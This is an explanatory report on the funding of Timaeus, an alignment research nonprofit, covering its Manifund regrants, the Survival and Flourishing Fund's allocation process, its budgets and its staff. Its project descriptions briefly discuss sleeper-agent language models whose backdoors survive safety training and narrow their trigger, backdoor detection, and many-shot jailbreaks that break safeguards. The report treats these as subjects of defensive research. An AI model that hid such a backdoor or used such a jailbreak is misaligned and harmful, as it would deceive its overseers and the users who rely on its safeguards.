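# How Timaeus was funded: Manifund regrantors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and later donors

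## What Timaeus was, its legal form and its budgets

Timaeus was a nonprofit that researched AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its tools came from singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of mathematical statistics about how models such as neural networks learn. It began in 2023 as a six-month project with $144,650, most of it from four regrantors on the funding site Manifund. A regrantor receives a budget from a donor and decides alone where it goes. By the spring of 2026 Timaeus had a team of about 20, and by August it had merged into Resolution, a larger nonprofit that also drew on the Alignment Team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

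Stan van Wingerden, Jesse Hoogland and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had been planning Timaeus since June 2023 and announced it on 22 October in *Announcing Timaeus* (2023). Hoogland, the executive director, and van Wingerden, who ran operations and finances, had both studied theoretical physics at the University of Amsterdam. Hoogland later cofounded a health-tech startup, and van Wingerden had been chief technology officer of a trading firm. Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, took on strategy and outreach.

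The research agenda came from Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. The launch post at first listed him as research director, but Timaeus later edited it to leave him out of the core team and credit him with establishing the agenda. He left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with mentors. The project's senior scientist therefore held a university post for more than a year after the launch, which probably kept the early budgets smaller.

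### Singular learning theory and developmental interpretability

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a score of how badly the network does on its data. The loss is like a landscape in which each point on the map is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. In textbook statistics, the best setting is a single point at the bottom of a bowl. But many of a neural network's weights can often change together without affecting what it computes, so the lowest ground is a whole set of points, with creases and crossings that mathematicians call singularities. Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory (SLT), worked out how learning goes in that case.

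The theory's main quantity is the learning coefficient, written λ. Take a network's trained weights and ask how much of the surrounding territory does almost as well. If a lot of it does, λ is low, and the network is simple in the sense that its weights need no precise setting. If very little does, λ is high. For the region around a setting *w*, after *n* training examples, the theory gives a cost known as the free energy, which is approximately

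F ≈ n · L(w) + λ · log n

where L is the average loss per example. An ideal Bayesian learner, one that spreads its belief over all possible weights according to how well they explain the data, concentrates on the region with the lowest F. Since *n* grows much faster than log *n*, a simple region with a mediocre loss can win while data are scarce and lose later to one that is more accurate and more complex. That switch is a phase transition.

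Developmental interpretability (DevInterp), Timaeus's first research programme, applies this idea to real training runs. It follows a network through training and looks for the points at which new structure forms, whereas much interpretability research examines a finished network to find out what its components do. Its main tool is an estimate of λ around the current weights, called the local learning coefficient (LLC). To calculate it, a program starts from those weights, makes a series of small, partly random changes to them, and records how much the loss rises on average. The hope at the launch was that evaluators could one day use such measurements to prevent dangerous capabilities or values from developing.

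An experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues illustrates the formula. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fit linear relationships from examples. The networks memorised the training tasks when there were few distinct ones and learned a general method when there were many. With an intermediate number, they learned the general method first and then switched to memorisation. In a February 2025 review of its work, Timaeus explained this switch as a competition between performance and complexity, because the memorised solution fits the training tasks better but has a higher LLC.

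The founders acknowledged that, although phase transitions do occur in neural networks, nobody knew how common they were or whether they made a good target for alignment work. When a commenter on the launch post pressed them, the team replied that Bayesian phase transitions in non-toy networks were "not established yet", though it was reasonably confident that they existed. The first grant was meant to settle this, but the results supported only a weaker form of the original hypothesis, because larger models did not show the sharp transitions seen in small ones. In a February 2024 update, Timaeus therefore began to write of "developmental stages", a term from biology, and concluded that enough important structure forms in such stages to make the approach viable. The team's next grant depended on this judgement, but it did publish the setback along with the success.

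Another doubt was whether LLC estimation would work on large models. By early 2025 Timaeus had run it on models with billions of parameters, and a few hundred samples were often enough for consistent estimates. By 2026 the programme had changed again and centred on "spectroscopy", which looks for structure inside a network by examining how it responds to small changes in its training data, and "patterning", which reverses that analysis to choose data that will produce a desired structure.

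### Fiscal sponsorship and Ashgro

When Timaeus launched, its fiscal sponsor was Ashgro, a US charity that specialises in AI safety projects. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project with no charitable status of its own.

The arrangement starts with an agreement between the project and the charity. Donors then give to the charity and name the project as the purpose. The charity holds the money, pays salaries and expenses from it, files the tax returns and checks that the spending serves a charitable end. The project's leaders do the research, recruit staff and find further donors. Convergence, another sponsor in the same field, describes much the same division of labour in *Fiscal Sponsorships for AI Safety Research*.

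According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, it generally offers "Model A" sponsorship, under which a project legally becomes a project of Ashgro and its lead becomes an Ashgro employee. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* explains that all the assets, debts and staff of a Model A project are the sponsor's. The fee is an internal charge on the sponsor's own restricted fund. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) warns that some sponsors supervise projects closely and restrict what the money can buy, while others give projects more freedom.

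A new project gains access to donors through Ashgro, a public charity with tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Many private foundations and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which a donor directs gifts) will give only to such charities. Setting up a charity is slow and expensive, and makes little sense for a project that may end after six months, as Timaeus might have in 2023. Murfet wrote under the launch post that running an academic group was familiar work but building a scientific institution was "a next-level problem".

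The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which organises grants from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, lists Ashgro Inc as the receiving charity for the "General Support of Timaeus" in the second half of 2023. Ashgro was the receiving charity again in the fund's 2024 round.

Ashgro charges between 5% and 10% of a project's revenue, depending on its size, number of employees and complexity. The rate that Timaeus paid is not public. The fee would be between $21,300 and $42,600 on the $426,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own process recommended in 2023. Convergence charges about 7%, though *Fiscal Sponsorships for AI Safety Research* applies that rate to a project's spending rather than its revenue.

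### Timaeus Research Inc.

Grants from 2025 give the recipient a different name. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025), the foundation's record of a $1,557,000 award dated January 2025, lists the recipient as "Timaeus Research". The full corporate name, Timaeus Research Inc., appears at the bottom of Timaeus' *Director of Operations*, a job advert that closed on 11 June 2025. The separate company therefore existed by mid-2025 and probably by January, although a funder can write or correct a grant record after the award date.

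The public record does not include Timaeus's exact date of formation or a ruling on its tax status from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The "Inc." in its name shows only that it was a corporation. Timaeus may also have moved away from fiscal sponsorship gradually, since the duties it listed for the new director included managing "relationships with fiscal sponsors".

No Form 990 is publicly available for Timaeus Research either. Larger US charities use this annual return to report their revenue, spending and the pay of their leading staff, and it would normally be the best source on an organisation like this one. There are innocent reasons for its absence. Money that Ashgro held for Timaeus belongs in Ashgro's return, mixed with that of its other projects. A charity that keeps its books by calendar year can, with the usual extension, file its 2025 return as late as November 2026, and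 publication takes longer. Without a return, outsiders cannot check what Timaeus spent in any year or what its directors earned. Its finances are visible only through grant records, appeals and job adverts, so the figures that follow are plans rather than records of spending.

### Budgets

The 2023 plan covered six months. Spread over that period, $144,650 comes to about $24,100 a month for a core team of four and the research assistants they were starting to hire. In its Manifund proposal, the team measured its output in papers. It promised to finish an analysis of phase transitions in a well-known toy model, repeat it for "induction heads" (components that language models use to continue a repeated pattern), and try the same methods on a range of other networks. The plan also included a fellowship to assess confidentially whether the research might speed up AI capabilities. At the launch,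 the founders wrote that they could use another $500,000 immediately and would seek $1 million to $5 million in the second quarter of 2024 if the research went well.

They had raised less than that by July 2024, when Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* put the total since October 2023 at $800,000. The same appeal sought $670,000 more, over eight months:

| Item | Amount | Share | Per month |
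|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and research assistants (3.4 FTE) | $355,000 | 53.0% | $44,375 |
| Core team and support staff (1.8 FTE) | $145,000 | 21.6% | $18,125 |
| Fiscal sponsorship and buffer | $85,000 | 12.7% | $10,625 |
| Compute | $55,000 | 8.2% | $6,875 |
| Travel and research retreats | $30,000 | 4.5% | $3,750 |
| Total | $670,000 | 100% | $83,750 |

FTE (full-time equivalent) means one person's full working time. Three quarters of the money was for people and less than a tenth was for compute, a modest share for a plan that involved models with billions of parameters. The budget for researchers comes to about $157,000 a year per full-time post. That is more than the top salary Timaeus advertised six months later, so it probably includes payroll taxes and benefits. At Ashgro's published rates, the sponsorship fee on the full sum would have been between $33,500 and $67,000, leaving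 a buffer of $18,000 to $51,500.

This budget covered named projects, not the whole organisation. Timaeus wanted to test whether the LLC could reveal hidden "backdoor" behaviour in a model, and to study why safety training sometimes conceals bad behaviour instead of removing it and how a long prompt full of examples breaks a model's safeguards. It also planned an evaluation that would examine a model's internals as well as its answers. The projects themselves would cost $510,000, with $100,000 to complete those that already had some funding and $410,000 for new ones. The remaining $160,000 would pay for two more research assistants and extra compute to speed up the work.

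The organisation then had 6.5 full-time-equivalent staff, compared with 5.2 in the appeal, and enough money to last until 1 January 2025. If the $800,000 was to run out on that date, spending from the launch until then averaged a little over $50,000 a month, well below the $83,750 in the table. The two figures overlap, because Timaeus also said the new money would extend its runway, the time it could keep operating, from six months to about a year. Some of the salaries in the table must therefore have been for people already on the team. Donors on Manifund gave $80,680, and other funders paid for the rest of the runway.

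### Staff and pay after 2024

In February 2025 Timaeus reported about $2.5 million in funding for the year, or some $208,000 a month, between eight and nine times the monthly rate of its first budget. It had eight people then and expected to have up to 12 soon. The operations advert that spring mentions a research team of 14, and in its spring 2026 hiring round Timaeus said it had about 20 people, spread over Berkeley, Melbourne, London and elsewhere. These counts are not strictly comparable, because some are of people and the 2024 figure is of full-time posts, but the growth is too large for the difference to matter much.

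Pay rose more slowly. In January 2025 Timaeus advertised four research and engineering posts at $70,000 to $140,000, depending on experience and location. The director of operations could expect $135,000 to $162,000 in Berkeley. A year later Timaeus was hiring contractors at $50 to $100 an hour, based on a salary band of $80,000 to $160,000 plus about 30% in place of benefits. The top of the range for spring 2026 was $200,000, including a 25% bonus for working at one of the three hubs. Without the bonus it was still $160,000, about 14% more than at the start of 2025.

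## Manifund: the 2023 regrants and the 2024 appeal

### How a regrant works

Timaeus's first money came through Manifund, a US charity with a website where anyone can publicly ask for funding. Applicants post a proposal, and donors and regrantors decide whether to fund it. No committee votes, so a regrantor can fund a proposal without persuading anyone else. According to Manifund's 2023 launch announcement, its staff then check that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission, and credit the money to an account on the site, from which the recipient withdraws it. Staff can veto a grant for any reason, but Manifund says it will "strongly defer" to the regrantor.

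Manifund took the idea of regranting from the FTX Future Fund, which tried it in 2022. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that year disrupted funding, and applicants to other grantmakers had to wait longer for answers. In May 2023 Manifund met an anonymous donor, "D", who liked the Future Fund's method and was willing to put about $1.5 million into regranting that year. In its review of 2023, Manifund describes two groups of regrantors. D chose five people with strong credentials, who had up to about $400,000 each. Manifund chose eleven more, who had about $50,000 each, and funded them from its own budget, mostly with a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

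Manifund also publishes the regrantor's name, the recipient, the amount and the regrantor's reasons. It recommends that grants unsuited to publication go through other funders. Many regrantors organise their comments under set headings: points in favour, reservations, how they decided the amount, and conflicts of interest. The reasons for Timaeus's first gifts are therefore recorded in unusual detail.

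The programme is still small by the standards of AI safety funding. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors up to mid-2026, totalling $5.1 million.

### The 2023 proposal

In their Manifund proposal, "Scoping Developmental Interpretability", the founders said they believed on theoretical and empirical grounds that phase transitions "dominate the training process", but admitted that the details were unclear. They planned to study networks whose internal structure researchers had already partly worked out, using the loss and several measures from SLT to look for transitions during training. At each transition, they would sort the weights by their role in the change and examine what the network was computing. They would then compare the results with the structures other researchers had found in the finished network.

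The team wrote that six months should give it a clear idea of "whether developmental interpretability has legs". It also wrote in the proposal that it expected to gather enough evidence to "confirm" that the programme was viable, so it was already fairly sure of the answer. It predicted concrete new alignment techniques within two years. The team had not yet secured any other funding, but the founders had already sent similar, somewhat broader requests to Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

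### The four regrantors and their reasons

The first donor was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had mentored Hoogland at MATS and knew the work of others on the team. He gave $100,000. In his comment he called the team "quite capable of tackling this problem" and said he was also excited about SLT itself. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Manifund's 2025 review of past grants, Richardson treats this gift as a model of what regranting is for. Donors could already see that Hubinger was an expert, and giving through him also let them use his private knowledge of a former student.

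Rachel Weinberg, who worked for Manifund and had helped build its website, considered a dominance assurance contract, in which people who pledge receive a bonus if the fundraising fails. She instead made a simpler matching pledge, offering to add 10% to other people's gifts, and Hubinger accepted her offer.

Marcus Abramovitch, a former professional poker player who ran a cryptocurrency hedge fund, gave $10,000. He wanted a wider range of approaches to interpretability and thought that, if SLT had merit, much of what is known in physics and chemistry would apply directly. He also thought that the researchers were good value for money and that the project would bring Murfet into the field. But he wrote that he was "not equipped to judge" SLT, and that the team did not seem to have thought through where it would go if it succeeded. He disclosed that he might hire van Wingerden as a consultant,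 but said that funding Timaeus probably made this less likely.

Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, gave $20,000 from a budget of $50,000. Hoogland had told him that one paper cost about $40,000, roughly a year of a research assistant's time, so Kidd paid for half a paper and invited other regrantors to fund the rest. He had been impressed by Hoogland as a MATS scholar in the winter of 2022–23 and by Murfet at a conference in Australia. He also saw a use for the many physicists and mathematicians who wanted to work on AI safety but had no obvious way in. He worried that Hoogland was young to run a research organisation, that Murfet was new to the field, and that the University of Melbourne might not be a supportive home. Even after reading several of their posts and watching several talks, he did not feel he fully understood the research direction.

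The published totals for these gifts vary a little. Richardson gives $143,200 for the four regrantors, while the project's full total was $144,650. The difference is an ordinary donor, Vincent Weisser, whose account shows three payments to the project that add up to $1,500. Weinberg's own amount follows if she added 10% to everyone's gift, including Weisser's:

| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
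| Evan Hubinger | $100,000 | 69.1% |
| Ryan Kidd | $20,000 | 13.8% |
| Rachel Weinberg (10% match, inferred) | $13,150 | 9.1% |
| Marcus Abramovitch | $10,000 | 6.9% |
| Vincent Weisser | $1,500 | 1.0% |
| Total | $144,650 | 100% |

The sum is correct to the dollar, and the regrantors' part, $143,150, rounds to Richardson's figure. A third total, $142,000, probably excludes Weinberg's match on the gifts from Abramovitch and Kidd, since the sum without that match is $141,650.

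The technical case for funding Timaeus rested largely on Hubinger, although several regrantors backed the proposal. Weinberg's money followed automatically from other people's. Abramovitch said he could not assess the theory, and Kidd, who only partly understood it, cited Hubinger's endorsement among his reasons. The comment from Hubinger that Manifund chose to quote is about the team. Richardson thinks backing from several regrantors counts in a proposal's favour because it means several experts have judged it worth funding, but that reasoning applies only weakly here.

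The donors were also close to one another and to Hoogland. Kidd wrote that Hoogland's time at MATS was not a conflict of interest. But when Kidd later funded another organisation with a MATS alumnus on its team, he listed that connection as a conflict because funders may judge MATS by what its alumni achieve. The same reasoning applies to Timaeus. These ties make the support of four donors weaker evidence in Timaeus's favour than it appears, though they don't make the gifts improper, since regranting is supposed to draw on personal knowledge.

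### What the early money changed

Manifund and Hoogland both say that the regrants let the work start sooner and helped attract other funders. In a statement for Richardson's review, Hoogland said the regrants were the team's first research funding and let it start "months earlier". Other funders could also see who was backing the work and why, and he was "pretty sure" that this played a significant role in winning later money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others.

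The claim about speed is easy to believe. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), which puts the return on these gifts at 53-fold, dates the first funding to August 2023 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to later that autumn, which matches the gap of a few months that Hoogland describes. Kidd commented that Hoogland and Murfet had told him they needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant. He thought that the larger funders were more reluctant than Manifund and Lightspeed, or at least slower. By February 2024, Timaeus had a team of six, including two research assistants.

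But some of the early results would have appeared without the regrants. In the same update, Timaeus noted that the first two papers on its list were mostly or entirely complete before the October launch. These were presumably the two dated 2023, including the study of phase transitions in a toy model that the founders had put first among their promised results. The regrants can have contributed little to that study. They more likely helped the work on transformers that followed.

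The effect of the public signal is harder to judge. Manifund wrote in 2025 that the comments by Hubinger and Kidd "likely helped" Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But the founders had applied there before any regrantor gave, so the regrants at most improved the application's chances. Richardson, in a post written to attract donors to regranting, concedes that Timaeus would probably have received the later funding regardless, though this was "not guaranteed". Hoogland is more confident, but he was a grateful recipient speaking for that same post, and he could not see the other funders' deliberations.

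Support from one funder can also discourage others. Once Abramovitch learned that the Survival and Flourishing Fund was supporting the team, he wrote that further Manifund grants were "off the table" for the time being. If the larger grant was coming anyway, the regrants gave the team a head start of a few months and some security, which were still useful to a project that had to hire people before it could produce anything.

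### Did phase transitions dominate training?

The fairest test of the grant is whether the founders answered the question they had asked for money to study. They found phase transitions in the toy model of superposition, a very small network that has to store more features than it has room for. In a special case, their collaborators could work out the transitions mathematically, and the LLC detected them.

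The results for transformers were less tidy. The team studied a language model with 3 million parameters and a model with 50,000 parameters that learned linear regression, both tiny by commercial standards, and found several distinct stages in their training. Timaeus explained in its 2024 appeal that during some stages the loss changes only slightly while the LLC drops substantially, which it took as a sign that the model had begun to compute its answers differently. This is a point in favour of the method, since somebody watching only the loss would have missed the change.

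The stages were not necessarily quick, however. Timaeus argued that they were still consistent with phase transitions in the Bayesian sense, because training steps are the wrong measure of how sudden a transition is. The theory concerns an ideal learner and does not require ordinary training to make the same shift suddenly. That defence is reasonable, but if a transition can be slow and barely show in the loss, it is harder to say what observation would count against the idea.

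Richardson put the result more strongly, writing that the programme's key insight about "the existence and significance of phase transitions has been validated" and that the programme had proved worth pursuing. He also called his post low-confidence and said he was not well placed to judge the research. He was right that transitions exist in small models, but his claim about their significance went further than the evidence. The founders had expected transitions to dominate training, then found a looser pattern in the models that most resemble real ones. The positive verdict on viability was mainly the team's assessment of its own agenda.

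Earlier in the review, Richardson had described the project as "big if true", with a strong thesis that might well be false. The grant succeeded by that standard, because for under $150,000 funders learned within months that the strong thesis probably did not hold for language models and that a weaker one might. The work also produced a measuring tool that other researchers could use.

### The 2024 appeal

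Timaeus sought $670,000 on Manifund in the summer of 2024 and received $80,680, or 12%. This was less than it had planned to spend in a month.

Manifund has not explained the shortfall. One likely reason is that Timaeus fitted the programme less well now that it had several other funders. Richardson later wrote that the best regrants go to early projects that larger funders might miss. Abramovitch had already stepped back for much the same reason.

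One donor was Adam Gleave, who heads the alignment research nonprofit FAR AI and managed grants at the Long-Term Future Fund from 2020 to 2022. Commenting on Timaeus's appeal, he praised Hoogland for quickly building a strong team that worked well together. He thought Timaeus deserved some credit for popularizing the study of networks during training, and noted that the interpretability team at EleutherAI, another research group, was now doing similar work.

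Gleave was much less sure about the theory. He had not had time to evaluate the research in depth and asked other donors not to defer to him on it. He had seen elegant approximations disappoint before, and gave the example of the neural tangent kernel, a theory that makes very wide networks tractable by treating their training as almost linear. It turned out not to explain much about how networks behave in practice. He therefore wanted more evidence than usual before he would believe in SLT. He gave anyway because he expected that, if the approach was a dead end, the team would eventually notice and move on to something better.

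Gleave declared two conflicts of interest, which he considered small. He informally advised Timaeus, meeting members of the team about once a month, and appeared on its website, but he had no board seat and nobody there reported to him. Hoogland also worked from FAR.Labs, the shared office that Gleave's organisation, FAR AI, runs. If Timaeus hired more people in the San Francisco Bay Area, they would probably work there too, and FAR AI might earn a little from the extra desks.

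Austin Chen, who approved the grant for Manifund, replied that Manifund does not generally require its donors and regrantors to be free of conflicts of interest, so long as they disclose them. He added that he would very likely support Gleave even if Gleave wanted to fund FAR AI itself. The following year, his colleague Richardson took a stricter view, questioning a $250,000 regrant that Dan Hendrycks had made to a project of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. Richardson argued that donors who value Hendrycks's organisation can give to it directly, so regranting adds something only when the regrantor finds good work elsewhere. Gleave's grant meets that standard because Timaeus was a separate organisation and his possible gain was small.

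### What became of the four projects

Hoogland closed the appeal in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work had ended, with a note on each of the four projects in Timaeus's plan. He wrote that the team did not try to complete all four, partly for lack of money and partly because its priorities had changed.

The evaluation of models' internals was supposed to come last and build on the other three. With only part of the money, the team started with it instead, working with the UK AI Security Institute under the name "singular psychometrics". The aim was to distinguish models that get the same score for different reasons. A model that has memorised a benchmark might have a different LLC from one that has learned the underlying skill. In early 2025 Hoogland expected to finish by the end of March, but the team never published the project. Other researchers had independently taken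 up some of its main ideas, including item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Some of the rest went into a later paper on compressing models, which the institute funded.

Timaeus did not build the backdoor detector either. The team had expected a model with a hidden trigger to process similar-looking inputs differently, and planned to expose the difference by measuring the LLC separately on each kind of input. Someone outside the project later detected backdoors with the Bayesian influence function, a closely related measure. This suggests that the idea was sound, though the result can't be credited to the appeal.

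The third project had the clearest published outcome. It started from work by Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents", language models they had deliberately trained to have a backdoor. Further training against the bad behaviour failed to remove it and taught the models to respond to a more specific trigger. Hubinger's team suspected that training favours simple changes, and hiding a behaviour may be simpler than unlearning it. Timaeus thought the free energy formula, which trades off accuracy against complexity, could make this suspicion precise.

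The conceptual half of that work became a position paper, *You Are What You Eat* (2025). It notes that most alignment techniques work by changing the data a model learns from, and argues that, because of the preference for simplicity that SLT predicts, data meant to teach complex human values may instead produce a simplistic and dangerous substitute. Timaeus continues the applied half in its research on patterning, where it tries to correct biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training.

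The team never began the fourth project, on many-shot jailbreaking, which uses long prompts to break a model's safeguards. Hoogland pointed instead to a 2026 study that addresses related questions. It examines how to draw out a model's abilities without backpropagation, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights.

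## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and smaller grantmakers

Jaan Tallinn provided more than half of the money that Timaeus raised up to July 2024, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a parallel programme, Lightspeed Grants. Together they awarded Timaeus $455,400 in the second half of 2023, over three times as much as the Manifund donors had given. The fund supported Timaeus again in 2024 and 2025. It announces exact amounts but not its reasons, so outsiders mostly have to infer its opinion of Timaeus from how it divided the money.

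### How the S-Process works

Tallinn leaves most of the choice between applicants to a panel of evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mainly about AI, was an evaluator in 2021, 2024 and 2025. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) writes that Tallinn created the fund largely so that he could credibly tell people these decisions were out of his hands. Otherwise, Mowshowitz explains, Tallinn would have had to wonder whether everyone he talked to wanted a donation.

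The fund calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". For each application they assess, evaluators enter a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. They vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their curves until the last meeting. Tallinn enters a curve for each evaluator, showing how much he values letting them direct another dollar. An algorithm then goes through the evaluators in turns, each time giving some of that evaluator's money to the applicant that would make the best use of it according to their curves.

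Suppose that two evaluators, Anna and Boris, each direct $20,000 in steps of $10,000, and that a lab and a school have applied. They value the money like this:

| Next $10,000 | Anna | Boris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, first | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Lab, second | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| School, first | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| School, second | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| School, third | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

Anna goes first and gives $10,000 to the lab, and Boris gives $10,000 to the school. Anna would have chosen the school next, because she scored its first $10,000 at 7, but Boris has already paid for that. She scored the school's second $10,000 at 5 and the lab's at 6, so she chooses the lab again. Boris gives his remaining money to the school, and each applicant ends up with $20,000. If the two had averaged their scores and spent a single budget, the school would have received $30,000 and the lab $10,000.

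The lab gets half the money although Boris thinks it worthless. The fund intends this. It says the process favours applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that all of them would be willing to fund, and warns that the results do not represent the panel's average opinion. The process suits a project like Timaeus, because few people could assess its theory and it needs only one well-informed supporter. The risk is that when several people make honest but uncertain estimates, the highest is likely to be too high.

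As safeguards, evaluators hear each other's objections before the amounts are final, and they can publicly disown a grant, which the fund then marks with an asterisk. None of Timaeus's awards has one. Tallinn can also adjust the final amounts. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-Process, is proud of it, but in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* he calls the fund "risk averse and opinionated" about the kinds of grants it allows, which limits what an enthusiastic evaluator can achieve.

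### Speculation grants

A full round takes months. For applicants who can't wait, the fund has about 40 "speculators", each of whom can approve an advance alone, in principle within a week of the request. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* says that a typical speculator has a budget of $400,000 and that all the money comes from Tallinn.

The fund normally deducts the advance from the amount later recommended in the round. Timaeus had a $40,000 advance in 2024 and a recommendation of $343,000, so it was due another $303,000. If an advance exceeds the recommendation, the applicant keeps the difference.

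Speculators don't receive money themselves, but their budgets grow or shrink according to how highly the next panel values their grants. In the fund's example, a speculator with $200,000 approves a $50,000 grant, and the panel's valuation later adds $99,000, leaving a budget of $249,000. This gives speculators an incentive to choose carefully, which Manifund's regrantors lack. But it rewards them for predicting what a panel will like a few months later, long before anyone can tell whether the research has succeeded.

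A speculation grant also guarantees that the panel will consider the application, so many are small. Most in the 2024 round were for $20,000 or less. Timaeus's was twice that, which suggests some enthusiasm, though the fund did not name the speculators behind each grant in its announcement.

### The three rounds

Timaeus received less from the S-Process each time, while the rounds themselves grew:

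| Round | Recommended for Timaeus | Whole round | Share | Speculation grant included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $426,000 | $9.16 million | 4.7% | None |
| 2024 | $343,000 | $19.01 million | 1.8% | $40,000 |
| 2025 | $276,000 | $34.33 million | 0.8% | $70,000 |

Competition probably explains part of the decline. In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Mowshowitz (2024) reported that applications had more than doubled since 2021 and were better, and he found the field of applicants even stronger in 2025. Timaeus also had larger funders by then. The fund's $276,000 would have covered less than six weeks of the $2.5 million budget Timaeus expected for 2025.

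All three awards were for general support, which Timaeus could spend on any of its work, so no particular paper can be traced to them.

#### 2023

Lightspeed's $29,400 is in addition to the $426,000 in the table. The two programmes had different evaluators but many of the same applicants, and Tallinn was the largest funder of both. To avoid giving anyone too much, Lightspeed set its amounts first, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund then decided each applicant's total and made up the difference. The combined $455,400 is therefore closer to one decision than to two independent endorsements, and Manifund reports it as a single $455,000 grant from the fund.

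The same round includes $20,000 for the organisers of a summit on SLT, with the Center for Applied Rationality as the receiving charity. The panel recommended the same amount that the organisers had already received as a speculation grant, so nothing more was due. The award supported the same field but is not part of Timaeus's total.

#### 2024

The 2024 round had six evaluators on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. The fund also created a "synthetic mean" evaluator, which directs some money according to the average of everyone's curves. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that all of Timaeus's $343,000 came from the Main Track.

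At least one Main Track evaluator must therefore have valued Timaeus highly. The fund publishes only the track's total, so readers cannot tell how many did, because one strong supporter could produce the same figure as six moderate ones.

The zeros are even harder to interpret. In the example above, Anna gives the school nothing although she thinks well of it. An evaluator on another track may likewise have approved of Timaeus but found better uses for a limited budget, especially if the Main Track was already paying for what Timaeus needed most. The same may be true of the synthetic mean. Simplex, another interpretability group, received $69,000 from it but only $74,000 in all, about a fifth of what Timaeus got, so money from the average evaluator may be a sign that an applicant has no strong supporter.

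Thirteen other applicants in that round also received money only from the Main Track, including MATS, which received $639,000. The zeros from the other tracks are weak evidence that support for Timaeus was narrow, though the $343,000 is not evidence that it was broad.

The Freedom Track allocated nothing to Timaeus that year. Mowshowitz, who was on the track, says he had limited funds and decided that direct support for alignment research was not a high enough priority, partly because other donors could easily see its value.

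#### 2025

A year later, most of the money came from the Freedom Track. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $195,000 from that track, $80,000 from the Main Track, $1,000 from the synthetic mean and nothing from the Fairness Track. At least two of the three Freedom Track evaluators, Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, had also served in 2024, so the track's decision to recommend nothing that year was clearly not a lasting judgement. But the fund says that evaluators crossed between tracks so often in 2025 that the division means less than it did.

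Mowshowitz also assessed Timaeus in his 2025 guide for donors. He gave it the highest of his three confidence levels and thought it could make good use of more than about $2 million. He wrote that it seemed "like a slam dunk" for anyone who wanted to fund interpretability. He leaves out organisations he would advise against, so every entry is at least somewhat favourable, but he also said he rated Timaeus above Simplex.

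Mowshowitz relied mostly on other people's opinions. He mentioned high praise from Evan Hubinger and fellow alignment researchers John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, and evidence that Timaeus had influenced research at leading AI companies. He thought its work was solid but admitted that he was "not so great at evaluating papers directly". Hubinger had made the first and largest Manifund regrant, and van Wingerden and colleagues had named him as an adviser at the launch. Because his opinion influenced both the Manifund funding and Mowshowitz's assessment, the two endorsements are less independent than they look. Mowshowitz does not say how much of the Freedom Track's $195,000, if any, came from him.

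### The 2025 matching pledge

Only $70,000 of the 2025 award was certain, and Timaeus already had it as a speculation grant. The other $206,000 was a matching pledge, under which Tallinn would add 75 cents to each dollar Timaeus raised elsewhere by 30 September 2026. Timaeus therefore needed about $274,700 in outside gifts to claim the full amount.

Applicants choose whether to ask for a pledge, and they set its rate and deadline. *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains how asking can raise an applicant's scores. The algorithm first calculates what each applicant would receive without matching, and how much good the evaluators think that money would do. It then repeats the valuation with the expected outside gifts included, divides the second result by the first, and multiplies every evaluator's curve for that applicant by the ratio. If the ratio for the lab in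 the example were 1.5, Anna's scores of 8 and 6 would become 12 and 9, and Boris's would still be zero.

A lower rate requires more outside money for each dollar pledged, so it comes with a bigger boost. Most applicants chose a rate of one to one, but Timaeus accepted a slightly lower one.

The boost makes sense if the pledge brings in money that would not otherwise have come, but the algorithm may also credit the pledge with gifts that were coming anyway. A gift counts if the money arrives after the announcement, even if the donor promised it earlier or has never heard of the pledge. Grants from foundations count too, though money from Tallinn or from organisations he funds does not. These generous rules made the $206,000 easier for Timaeus to collect.

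The announcement came before the fundraising, so it cannot show whether Timaeus met the target. Manifund reports that Timaeus received two grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million, from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). Either grant would have covered the match several times over if the money arrived after the announcement and Timaeus had not excluded this donor in its application. Hoogland lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among Timaeus's later funders in his August 2026 note on the Manifund appeal, but gives no amounts.

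With Lightspeed included, the awards from 2023 to 2025 come to $1,074,400. Without the pledge they come to $868,400.

### The Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF and the Foresight Institute

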